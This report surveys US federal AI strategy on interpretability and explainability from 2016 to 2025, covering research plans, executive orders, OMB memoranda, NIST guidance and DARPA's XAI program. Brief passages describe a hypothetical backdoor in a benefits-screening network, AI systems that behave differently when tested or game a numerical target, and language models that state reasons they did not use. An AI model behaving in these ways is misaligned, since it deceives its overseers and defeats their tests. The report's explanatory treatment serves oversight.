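# Interpretability and explainability in US federal AI strategy, 2016–2025

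## The documents, their legal force and the ways a model can be understood

Explainability is the degree to which people can account for an AI system's outputs in terms they can understand. Machine-learning researchers usually use the related term "interpretability" to mean understanding how a model works internally. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards, uses it to mean making sense of an output in its context of use. Since 2016 the White House and federal agencies have asked for both, under these names and several others, in research plans, presidential orders, management memoranda and calls for research proposals.

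The problem behind these requests comes from the way engineers build most current AI. In the expert systems of the 1980s, as the National Science and Technology Council (2016), in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, described them, developers collected knowledge from a human expert and wrote it down as "if-then" rules. Anyone who wanted to know why such a system gave an answer could look up which rules had applied. Deep learning works differently. A deep network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit computes something like

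h = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's are weights, b is an offset, and g is a simple fixed function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". The result goes on to the next layer. Nobody picks the weights by hand. A training algorithm starts them at random and adjusts them, over a great many examples, in whatever direction reduces the network's errors.

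A model's builders can print out every weight and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Every step is arithmetic, and nothing need be secret, but they lack a way to translate the weights into an explanation, because a large model has billions of them and a single weight rarely means anything on its own. The White House acknowledged in July 2025 that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, from the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies).

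### A denied claim, and four things one might want to know

In an invented example, a federal agency uses a deep network to screen disability claims. The network takes in 40 facts about each claimant, such as age, work history, diagnoses and dates of treatment, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The agency denies any claim that scores below 0.5. One claimant scores 0.31, so the agency denies the claim.

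She wants a reason she can act on. If she learns from the letter that her file shows only two months of treatment, she can send the missing records or argue that two months is enough. Giving a reason can also be a legal duty. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action over Idaho's programs for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), the plaintiffs complained that the state had cut their assistance without adequate notice or procedural protections. The ACLU of Idaho, which was on the winning side, reports in *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* that the federal court agreed that Idaho "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights and hence violates due process".

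An auditor wants records of which past claims the developers used for training, what tests the agency ran and how often the network erred, which version was running on the day of the denial, and who approved it. Federal documents usually call this traceability. With good records, the auditor might discover that the training examples came from years in which the agency wrongly denied many similar claims, even if the auditor has no idea how the weights turn 40 facts into 0.31.

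Conversely, an institution can lose track of how an algorithm works even when the algorithm is simple enough to understand. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of Medicaid home care, said in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for over a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". De Liban eventually worked it out himself, which no lawyer could do for a large neural network by reading its weights. His success suggests that the obstacle in Arkansas was staffing and paperwork more than mathematics.

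A security officer worries instead that someone at the contractor may have planted a Trojan, or backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The network might score ordinary claims sensibly but approve any claim that lists one particular clinic code. The agency's test claims never contain that code, so the network would pass every test. The denied claimant's letter and the auditor's file would also look normal. To find the Trojan, someone has to search for triggers or for traces that planting it left in the weights.

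Finally, an engineer may want an account of the internal computation, meaning the intermediate quantities the network computes from the 40 facts and how it combines them into the score. She might find that a group of units in a middle layer tracks the claimant's distance from the nearest hospital, and that this quantity lowers the score. That would help her predict how the network will treat claims unlike any in the tests. It would also help with the claimant's letter and perhaps with the search for a Trojan. But even a complete account would not show the auditor where the training data came from or who signed the approval.

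### Three technical approaches

The agency could avoid much of the difficulty by using an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that people can follow the whole calculation, such as a scorecard. A scorecard might give 3 points for a doctor's finding of severe impairment, 2 for a year without work and 1 for being over 55, with approval at 4 points or more. A 60-year-old who has been out of work for a year, with no such finding on file, gets 3 points and a denial, and can see that the finding would have raised the total to 6. Because the scorecard is both the model and the explanation, the explanation cannot misdescribe the model, though the model can still be wrong about the claimant. Simple models are often nearly as accurate as deep networks on data arranged in columns, like a benefits file, but generally not on images and free text, which is why the other approaches exist.

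A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a network's output afterwards, without changing the network. One common method changes the inputs slightly and observes how the score changes. Another fits a simple formula that imitates the network on cases close to the claimant's, then takes the reasons from that formula. With either method, the explanation may not match what the network did.

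A method that changes one input at a time can miss the combined effect of two inputs. Suppose lengthening the claimant's treatment record from two months to twelve raises her score only from 0.31 to 0.33, and shortening her distance from the hospital raises it only to 0.32, but doing both raises it to 0.70. The method would show little effect from either fact, even though together they decided the case.

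In mechanistic interpretability, researchers reverse-engineer a trained network's computations into parts that people can understand. They look for units, or combinations of units, that respond to a recognizable feature, and then intervene to test their account of the mechanism. For instance, they might switch off the supposed "distance from hospital" units to see whether the score changes as predicted. Without such an intervention, the account may be plausible but is untested. This is the most laborious of the approaches, and an account of one part of a network may leave most of the rest unexplained.

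### Who has to comply

Federal officials have asked for these things through instruments of very unequal force.

A strategic plan sets research priorities but is not binding. The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, wrote in 2016 that its plan "does not define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies". Agencies would pursue the plan's objectives as their own missions, authorities and budgets allowed. The plan came with no funding of its own. The government was already investing about $1.1 billion a year in unclassified AI research, which Congress funds through the agencies' budgets. Such plans have no expiry date, and newer versions build on the earlier text. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept the eight existing strategies and added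 a ninth, on international collaboration. The 2025 AI Action Plan is more specific and often names the agency that should lead, but in AGORA's copy each list is headed "Recommended Policy Actions".

An executive order is a directive from the president to the executive branch. *Executive Orders*, an introduction for Congress (Richards 2021), explains that an order can have the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. It stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, unless a court strikes it down or someone with the authority modifies or revokes it. A later president can normally modify or revoke it immediately and without consulting anyone, unless Congress has written the order into statute. Congress can also withhold the funds needed to carry out an order.

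Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020), shows both the strength and the limits of executive orders. Agencies "shall adhere" to its principles, one of which is that the operations and outcomes of their AI be "sufficiently understandable". But the order excludes the Department of Defense and agencies that lie wholly within the intelligence community. It provides no funding, and agencies carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so the denied claimant could not sue the agency for violating it.

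A president can revoke an executive order quickly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The effect of a revocation on work that agencies have already done under the order is less clear. Trump revoked the order in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which left the agencies' actions in place but told two senior advisers to review them and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* says the repeal nullified the order without addressing those actions, which is accurate only for the immediate effect.

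The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, turns statutes and presidential policy into working instructions. Some of its memoranda have expiration dates, and others last until OMB rescinds them, according to *OMB Memoranda* on the federal technology site CIO.gov. Its current memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, replaced the Biden-era M-24-10 in April 2025. According to AGORA's copy of *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum applies to every executive department and agency, including independent regulators. It exempts AI that is part of a national security system, but the Department of Defense must follow it for its other systems. Agencies must find the resources to carry it out themselves.

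Of these documents, M-25-21 would help the denied claimant most. OMB presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it is a principal basis for decisions on federal benefits. The agency would therefore have to test the network before using it, summarize the data behind it, and give the claimant timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". If the network did not comply, the agency would have to stop using it unless its chief AI officer had waived the requirement in writing. The memorandum does not require the agency to tell her why she scored 0.31, although due process might.

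NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a different kind of document, a voluntary framework. Tabassi (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, describes it as a resource for organizations of all sizes and in all sectors. It provides no funding and has no legal force unless a contract, regulation or statute requires its use. It stays current until NIST revises or withdraws it.

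A department's principles bind only the people who work for it. They don't provide funding, and a later secretary can replace them. The Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, including "traceable", after the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had consulted experts for 15 months (*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*).

Research solicitations are the only instruments here that fund research on understanding models. In a solicitation, an agency describes a problem, invites proposals and pays the teams it selects. A solicitation puts no duty on the public or on other agencies, but a team that accepts an award must do the work it agreed to, often against milestones and measurements that the agency sets. That obligation ends with the award. Solicitations reach a few dozen research groups at most, while some of the other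 instruments reach the whole executive branch.

### The documents in order

| Date | Document | Instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2016 | National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan | Strategic plan |
| February 11, 2019 | Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI | Executive order |
| June 2019 | Research plan, 2019 update | Strategic plan |
| February 24, 2020 | Department of Defense ethical principles for AI | Departmental principles |
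| December 3, 2020 | Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government | Executive order |
| January 26, 2023 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Voluntary framework |
| May 2023 | Research plan, 2023 update | Strategic plan |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Executive order |
| March 28, 2024 | M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | OMB memorandum |
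| January 20, 2025 | Executive Order 14148, revoking Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to AI leadership | Executive order |
| April 3, 2025 | M-25-21, replacing M-24-10 | OMB memorandum |
| July 23, 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | Strategic plan |

### Words, activity, decisions

Legal force settles what agencies owed. What they did is a separate matter, and evidence about it comes at three levels.

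At the lowest level, an agency repeats a document's words. This is easy to establish by comparing texts, but it proves little. In M-25-21, for example, OMB cites Executive Order 13960 several times, yet reduces the order's requirement for understandable AI to a line in which it asks that agency policies aim for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible".

At the next level, an agency starts an activity, such as a funding program, an inventory of its models or a round of tests. Dates and budgets matter because a program may be older than the plan that seems to have caused it, or might have started anyway. A program's existence does not by itself establish a document's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what agencies did and what they would have done without the document.

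At the highest level, a finding about a model changes an agency's decision. For example, the agency withdraws its screening network because an engineer found the hospital-distance units, refuses delivery of a model because a scan found a Trojan, or reopens the claim that scored 0.31. Evidence of such changes is the hardest to get because it requires records of both the decision and the finding behind it, and agencies seldom publish either.

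## Explainability in the research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

In each of the White House's three national research plans for AI, its science council asked for systems that people can understand. Each plan keeps the numbered strategies of the one before, but by 2023 the council had replaced its main 2016 passages on explanation with new ones meant for different readers.

### Three reasons for wanting explanations in 2016

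In June 2016 a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council asked for a plan, and a task force of officials from the agencies that would pay for the research delivered one in about four months. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation co-chaired the task force with Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services. John Launchbury of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was a member. DARPA had invited proposals for its explainable AI program in August, two months before the plan came out.

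Strategy 4, on safety and security, lists explainability and transparency first among its research needs, ahead of trust, verification, protection against attacks and long-term safety. The council used the two words interchangeably. It wrote that deep learning was "opaque to users", a particular problem in medicine, where doctors need explanations to justify a diagnosis or a treatment. Decision trees had built-in explanations but were "generally less accurate". Researchers therefore had to develop systems "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results to users".

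Read literally, "intrinsically" rules out post-hoc explanation and requires a system as accurate as a deep network and as readable as a decision tree.

The medical example also fits poorly with another in the same plan. The council described a 2016 contest to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The best AI system had an error rate of 7.5% and a pathologist 3.5%, but combining their predictions reduced the rate to 0.5%. The council's account of that gain involves no explanations. A doctor might still need reasons to defend a diagnosis to a patient or a court, but the council conflated that need with the need to get the diagnosis right.

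In Strategy 3, on ethics and law, the council wanted decisions that are "transparent and easily interpretable by humans" so that people could examine them for bias. This purpose differs from helping a doctor, because a system could give every patient a plausible reason and still treat one group worse. The pattern might show up only when someone compared thousands of cases.

Strategy 1, on long-term research, treats explanation as an ability that machines should have. "Attaining human-like AI requires systems to explain themselves", the council wrote, and it expected better tutoring systems and assistants as a result. The passage does not mention people using explanations to check the system.

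### What the 2019 update kept, added and moved

The Trump administration ordered a refresh of the plan in August 2018. On February 11, 2019, while the work was under way, the president signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. This was a government-wide effort to keep the country's lead in AI through research funding, access to data and computing, technical standards and training. In the updated plan, the National Science and Technology Council quoted the order's passages on public trust, civil liberties and privacy. None of those passages mentions explanation, so the council had to connect them to explainability itself.

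The 2019 plan reprinted the 2016 text of each strategy, with minor edits elsewhere, and the council put its additions in shaded boxes above. The sentence about decision trees and the mention of doctors both remained. This caused some confusion about which administration had written what. HealthExec's *8 AI strategies the White House plans to pursue, push* reported that the Trump administration was calling for more understandable AI, but it cited the sentence about decisions "easily interpretable by humans", which officials had written under President Obama.

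In the overview, the council added that "truly trustworthy AI requires explainable AI" and that this takes a comprehensive understanding of the system by "the human user and the human designer". The mention of the designer was new, since the three 2016 passages were about the people who would receive explanations. In Strategy 1, the council added that AI must be "explainable and understandable" before its use can become widespread. In Strategy 2, it linked explanation to teamwork between people and machines.

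The 2019 plan also began to move explainability from safety, where it had led the list of needs in 2016, to ethics. The new text in Strategy 3 treats explainability as a technical means to ethical and legal ends, and the council listed DARPA's program there. The new text in Strategy 4 is mostly about attacks, corrupted training data and formal verification. It contains little on explanation beyond a warning that growing complexity may make decisions harder to explain and a reference to Strategy 3.

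### What the public had asked for

The National Science and Technology Council received nearly 50 public comments in 2018. It said they reaffirmed the 2016 plan and, on the update's web page, described them as calling for "greater attention to making AI trustworthy". This description is accurate, but *Trends in Responses to the RFI*, an unsigned summary of 42 of the comments, is more specific. It lists five respondents under explainability: IBM, Princeton, the American Medical Association, the Association for Computing Machinery, and a joint submission from two California universities. It lists nine under removing bias and nine under workforce needs. The summary does not include explainability in its list of the most prominent themes.

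The count of five is too low. According to notes further down in the same summary, Indiana University wanted more emphasis on explanation, the California Institute of Technology raised interpretability, and IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, asked for ways to verify and explain deep neural networks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was skeptical and warned that transparency would not guarantee accurate or unbiased results. Overall, a substantial minority wanted research on explanation, and universities were prominent among them.

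The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, set out most clearly what explanations are for. In its comment, which appears in NITRD's *AI RFI Responses* (2018) (NITRD is the federal program that coordinates computing research), the association wrote that very few AI systems could explain their reasoning. It wanted them to do so for these purposes:

- people and computers could work together effectively and safely;
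- people could reach an appropriate level of trust;
- investigators could examine a decision afterwards, possibly for legal purposes;
- developers could find and repair errors in the system.

The association also asked whether researchers could reach a better theoretical understanding of particular methods, such as deep learning.

The council cited this comment in Strategy 1, and a passage in Strategy 4 about borrowing from safety engineering closely follows the association's wording. But the council did not adopt the comment's list. The 2019 additions cover teamwork and trust well, and their mention of the "human designer" may reflect the last item on the list. They include nothing about investigating a decision after the fact.

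### The 2023 rewrite

For the next update the council stopped reprinting the old text and merged it with new material. This is what became of the 2016 passages:

| 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy 1: human-like AI has to explain itself | Same text, plus a claim that widespread use depends on explainability | Passage gone; a call for ways to explain and interpret the outputs of large models |
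| Strategy 3: people should be able to interpret decisions and find bias | Same text, plus explainability as a technical means to ethical ends | Passage gone; a distinction between explainability and interpretability |
| Strategy 4: doctors need explanations; decision trees are less accurate | Same text, plus a warning about growing complexity | Passage gone; a question about how much testing is enough |

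In Strategy 3 the National Science and Technology Council now separated two problems. The first was the hard technical problem of explaining and auditing deep learning models. Even after researchers solved it, they would still have to make sure "that users can make sense of system behavior in context (i.e., interpretability)". This is NIST's sense of the word, probably because ten of the 27 people on the writing team came from NIST, including Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's risk framework.

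The council then asked for research into communication, which is unusual in a computer science plan. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well others understand them, so an engineer will tend to think an explanation they wrote is clearer than it is. The claimant in the invented disability case might get a letter that correctly names her two months of treatment and still not know which records to send. Someone has to test the letter on readers to find out whether they know what to do.

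In Strategy 4, the council wrote that the "fundamental question" was how much testing is sufficient before deploying systems that are "non-deterministic and/or not fully explainable". The council had asked researchers in 2016 to get rid of opacity, but here it accepted that some systems would go into use without a full explanation and asked what could make up for that.

The council did not answer the question, but elementary statistics can answer part of it. If a system fails with probability p on each case, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. This bound holds only for cases drawn from the same source as the tests. It doesn't usefully limit the risk from a Trojan whose trigger never occurs in the tests, or from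 a system that behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. More tests of the same kind don't help much with those risks, and a tester would need other evidence.

The same strategy mentions "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", along with specification gaming, where a system meets a numerical target without doing the intended task. The 2016 plan was less blunt but proposed more, calling for architectures that monitor themselves, ways to confine a system during evaluation, and methods for learning people's values. In 2023 the council wrote that the long-term risks were hard to quantify and needed more research, but it did not connect them with interpretability.

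### No request for work on internal mechanisms

None of the three plans' strategies on fundamental research, collaboration, ethics or safety includes reverse-engineering trained networks so that people can check them. A few passages come close. In 2016 the council wanted theory to explain why machine learning "often work[s] well in practice", a question about methods in general rather than what a particular network has learned. In 2019 it wanted designers to have a "comprehensive understanding", which could include internal mechanisms, but it did not say so.

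The passage closest to a case for mechanistic interpretability is in Strategy 1 of the 2023 update. The National Science and Technology Council wrote there that a better understanding of "how deep networks construct effective representations" could lead to new designs. Representations are the intermediate quantities inside a network, which mechanistic interpretability also studies. However, the benefits the council named were networks that handle uncertainty better and need less training data. Just before this, the council wrote that theoretical understanding of what AI can and cannot do is critical for safe use. A generous reader could combine the two statements into an argument for mechanistic interpretability, but the council did not make that argument itself.

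This was hardly an oversight in 2016, when few people worked on the subject, but it looks more like one in 2023. By then, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues had traced a car detector in an image network back to earlier units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies (*Zoom In*, 2020), and other groups had begun similar work on language models.

### Are self-explaining models less accurate?

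The 2016 plan argued for new research on the grounds that models with built-in explanations, such as decision trees, are generally less accurate. To build a tree, an algorithm finds the question that best separates the training cases (say, "Is the patient over 65?"), then repeats this within each group. Anyone can explain a prediction by reading off the questions that led to it.

The council was right that single trees are usually less accurate than ensembles, which add up the predictions of hundreds of trees and are impossible for a person to read. But a single tree built this way is far from the best interpretable model available.

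Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful variables, a carefully built simple model often does as well as a complicated one. She also noted that DARPA's 2016 call for proposals had illustrated the trade-off with a chart that was not based on actual data.

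Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than a hundred facts. A program that Rudin helped develop produced a one-sentence model from records in Broward County, Florida, that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three.

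COMPAS may be a weak baseline, and recidivism is hard for anyone to predict. Still, Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, independently got a similar result. A formula using only age and number of prior convictions was correct about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, and a more flexible model did no better than the formula.

Rudin also offered a reason to expect such results. Let F be the class of models under consideration, L(f) the error of a model f on the data, and f* the best model in the class. The models that do almost as well as the best one form the set

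R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

where θ is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set is large, there is a good chance that at least one model in it is simple. It tends to be large when luck decides much of the outcome, because then a complicated model has little extra pattern to capture. Crime, illness and loan default are all like that. This is an argument about what is likely, though, and it doesn't guarantee a simple model in any given case.

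She also objects to post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a network perfectly would amount to the same model, so nobody would need the network. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which ones.

Critics have replied that an interpretable model may not deliver the benefits people want from it, though this does not show that the trade-off exists. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that supposedly simple kinds of model become unreadable as they grow, so a formula with thousands of terms may be no clearer than a network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple model's workings were better at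 predicting its output, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it and worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argued that doctors should care more about whether careful studies have shown a system to be accurate than about whether its outputs can be explained. He reasoned that doctors already routinely prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

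The best answer to London I know of in the medical literature is the pneumonia study *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015).

The researchers used an additive model to predict which patients would die. The model represents the contribution of each fact about a patient as a separate curve that a reader can inspect. It ranked patients slightly better than an ensemble of trees, scoring 0.86 against 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The curves also showed that the model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. This pattern appeared in the records because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, and a test on the same records would have counted the error as a correct prediction.

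Larger comparisons on tabular data (data in rows and columns) mostly support Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer, Weinzierl and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared additive models with standard opaque ones on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. But opaque models keep improving. Hollmann, Müller, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, beat the best tree ensembles on data sets of up to 10,000 rows with a large pretrained network. For a benefits file, then, an interpretable model often sacrifices almost no accuracy, but an agency would have to measure the loss on its own data.

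For language, there is a real trade-off between interpretability and capability, at least with current methods. A single word means little by itself, so there are no ready-made columns for a scorecard to add up, and no simple model comes near the abilities of a large language model. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which small language models were trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. The computations became much easier to trace, but at a given size the models became less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights.

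Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, which looks like what the council wanted in 2016, but these are not always the real reasons. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin et al. (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

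By 2023 the council had softened its position. Strategy 4 of that year's update lists "trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy" among the open questions in AI security.

### What the plans could command

The National Science and Technology Council could not make an agency study the trade-off. In the cover letter to the council's June 2019 update, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios repeated the 2016 disclaimer that the plan set no research agendas for agencies. The plan instead gave "an expectation for the overall portfolio."

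According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI*, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, wanted the council to replace ideals with specific outcomes, assign a lead agency to each, track progress, and have the White House check agencies' budget requests against the plan. The Software & Information Industry Association instead wanted a plan that would not mandate research by particular agencies. The 2019 update included no such mandate, as the association had wanted.

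Any one agency can easily leave an expectation for the whole portfolio to the others. Executive Order 13859 was firmer, stating that the heads of research agencies "shall consider AI as an agency R&D priority" when they drew up budgets. But the requirement covered AI in general, and only as appropriate to each agency's mission, so an agency could have complied by spending all its AI money on better robot vision and none on explainability.

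The plans did not bind anyone outside the government either. The council wrote in 2019 that the update did not recommend regulation, and in 2023 it left regulation to other documents. The passage about doctors who need explanations therefore required nothing of hospitals or software companies. The 2023 update includes a section on evaluating how agencies carry out the plan. In April 2025, the White House began collecting comments for a successor.

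## Explanations tested on users: DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA paid research teams to build AI systems that explain themselves and to test the explanations on people. According to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit, DARPA formulated the program, called Explainable AI or XAI, in 2015, a year before the first national research plan. DARPA posted the solicitation on August 10, 2016, and accepted proposals until November 1. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021.

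DARPA's solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), was about an end user who relies on a system's output and so needs to know the reasons for it. Applicants asked how much this user would know, and DARPA answered in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the user is an expert in the subject but not in machine learning.

### Two problems and twelve teams

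DARPA chose two problem areas. In data analysis, an algorithm sifts video, images and other records and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who decides which to report or pursue. Such algorithms raise many false alarms and perform worse as the data change. In autonomy, an operator tries out a simulated vehicle, such as a drone, that has learned its behavior by trial and error, and then decides which missions to give it.

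Eleven teams built systems. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy, and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

DARPA spent $11.1 million on the program in fiscal year 2017, according to its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018). The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. If Congress granted the full request, funding totaled about $73 million before the program's final year. Charles River Analytics, one of the contractors, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million.

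DARPA planned 18 months of demonstrations on problems the teams picked themselves, followed by 30 months of tests on common problems defined by the government evaluator. The second part of this plan seems to have loosened by 2019, when Gunning, who managed the program, and Aha, who led its evaluation, wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that developers and the evaluator would both select the later problems. Without common problems, it is hard to rank the eleven systems.

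### What counted as a good explanation

The psychology team supplied a model of how explanations should work. An explanation should first improve the user's mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works and where it fails. A better mental model should then improve the user's performance on the task and lead to appropriate trust, where the user follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

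To measure each step, evaluators could ask users to predict what the system would do in a new situation, score their work on the task, and check whether they knew when to rely on the system. They also collected satisfaction ratings. The 2016 framework listed one more ability, correcting the system's mistakes, as "extra credit".

Task performance and appropriate trust can come apart, which matters for reading the results. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice and is right with probability p. A user accepts its right answers with probability a and its wrong answers with probability b. Since rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, the user decides correctly with probability

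p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, a user accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and so decides correctly 72% of the time. With explanations, the user accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, and decides correctly 78% of the time. This is an improvement, but it is still below the 80% the user would score by accepting every answer, and the user now catches only one error in ten instead of four in ten.

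The evaluation framework for the first formal tests, in fall 2018, had four conditions. Users worked with explanations, without them, with partial explanations, or with a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. The framework included the standard system because making a model explainable might make it less accurate, and users might be no better off with a worse answer even if it came with a clear explanation.

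These measures are mostly about the user, and none directly tests whether the explanation is true of the model. Users could rate an explanation's accuracy, but they could not inspect the model to check it. DARPA had even suggested that teams might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Prediction tests catch some false explanations, because a user who has learned the wrong account will often predict badly, but they can miss one that gives the wrong reasons and still fits familiar cases. NIST later made the accuracy of explanations a separate principle.

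### Three ways to build an explainable system

DARPA wanted a range of designs because it expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha sorted the methods into deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction.

Deep explanation means changing a deep network, or adding to it, so that it learns features people can recognize. Raytheon BBN's system answered questions about images. The team matched individual units in the network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could report that an object "is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It also highlighted the parts of the image that influenced its answer, retrieved similar training examples and gave reasons for rejecting other answers. Matching units to concepts is close to mechanistic interpretability, although a unit that responds to wheels may still contribute little to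 the answer "bicycle".

Some teams replaced the opaque model with a more structured, interpretable one. The University of Texas at Dallas used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees. These models represent probabilities in a form that lets a computer answer queries efficiently. The team tried its system on cooking videos, where a query might be how likely it is that someone is slicing vegetables, given the objects in view. Users could explore the model, correct it and add background knowledge.

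Model induction produces post-hoc explanations by experimenting on an existing model. Charles River Analytics' system, CAMEL, searched a trained network for its representations of concepts that a user had defined. It then systematically included or removed those concepts and recorded how the output changed. It built a causal model from the results and gave the user a narrative about the main causes. The team demonstrated CAMEL on a pedestrian detector and on a program that plays the Atari game Amidar. CAMEL looked inside the network, although DARPA had described model induction as treating the model "as a black box", so DARPA's categories were rather loose in practice.

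### What happened when people used the explanations

The Oregon State University team published an unusually candid account of its experiments, *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). The first experiment involved 124 people and a simple strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank chooses which of four quadrants to attack. One group got no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most influenced the AI's choice, a third saw bars showing the reward the AI predicted for each action, and the fourth saw both.

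Over two hours, participants went through 14 of the AI's decisions, predicting each one before seeing it. At the end they described in writing how the AI worked. Only the group given both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the group given no explanations. Predictions were erratic in every group, and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice. Reward bars helped with prediction more than saliency maps did.

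The researchers suspected that the AI was hard to understand because it had no explicit model of its world. They built another AI for a game based on StarCraft II, which planned by searching a tree of possible futures, and showed users the tree. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the full tree made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw only the immediate options. These counts measure how much the students used the explanations, not whether they were right about the AI.

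The team got its best result by keeping the explanations the same and changing how people used them. In the 1970s the Army developed the after-action review, in which soldiers go over what should have happened, what did happen and why. Dodge and colleagues adapted it into a seven-step procedure for assessing an AI. They gave two groups the same explanations and asked them to find flaws in the AI's reasoning, but only one group followed the procedure. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports per person, compared with 6.3 for the other. It also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of its reports were correct. Most of the other studies had treated an explanation as something to deliver to the user, but in this one the same explanations helped people much more when they had a method for working through them.

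Rutgers University, working with GE Healthcare, explained an algorithm for detecting collapsed lungs by showing radiologists a few well-chosen example images. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of slides by Turek, the program's last manager, reported that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. They had evidently learned something about the algorithm beyond what they knew about lungs, which is good evidence that their mental model of it improved but doesn't show that their diagnoses did.

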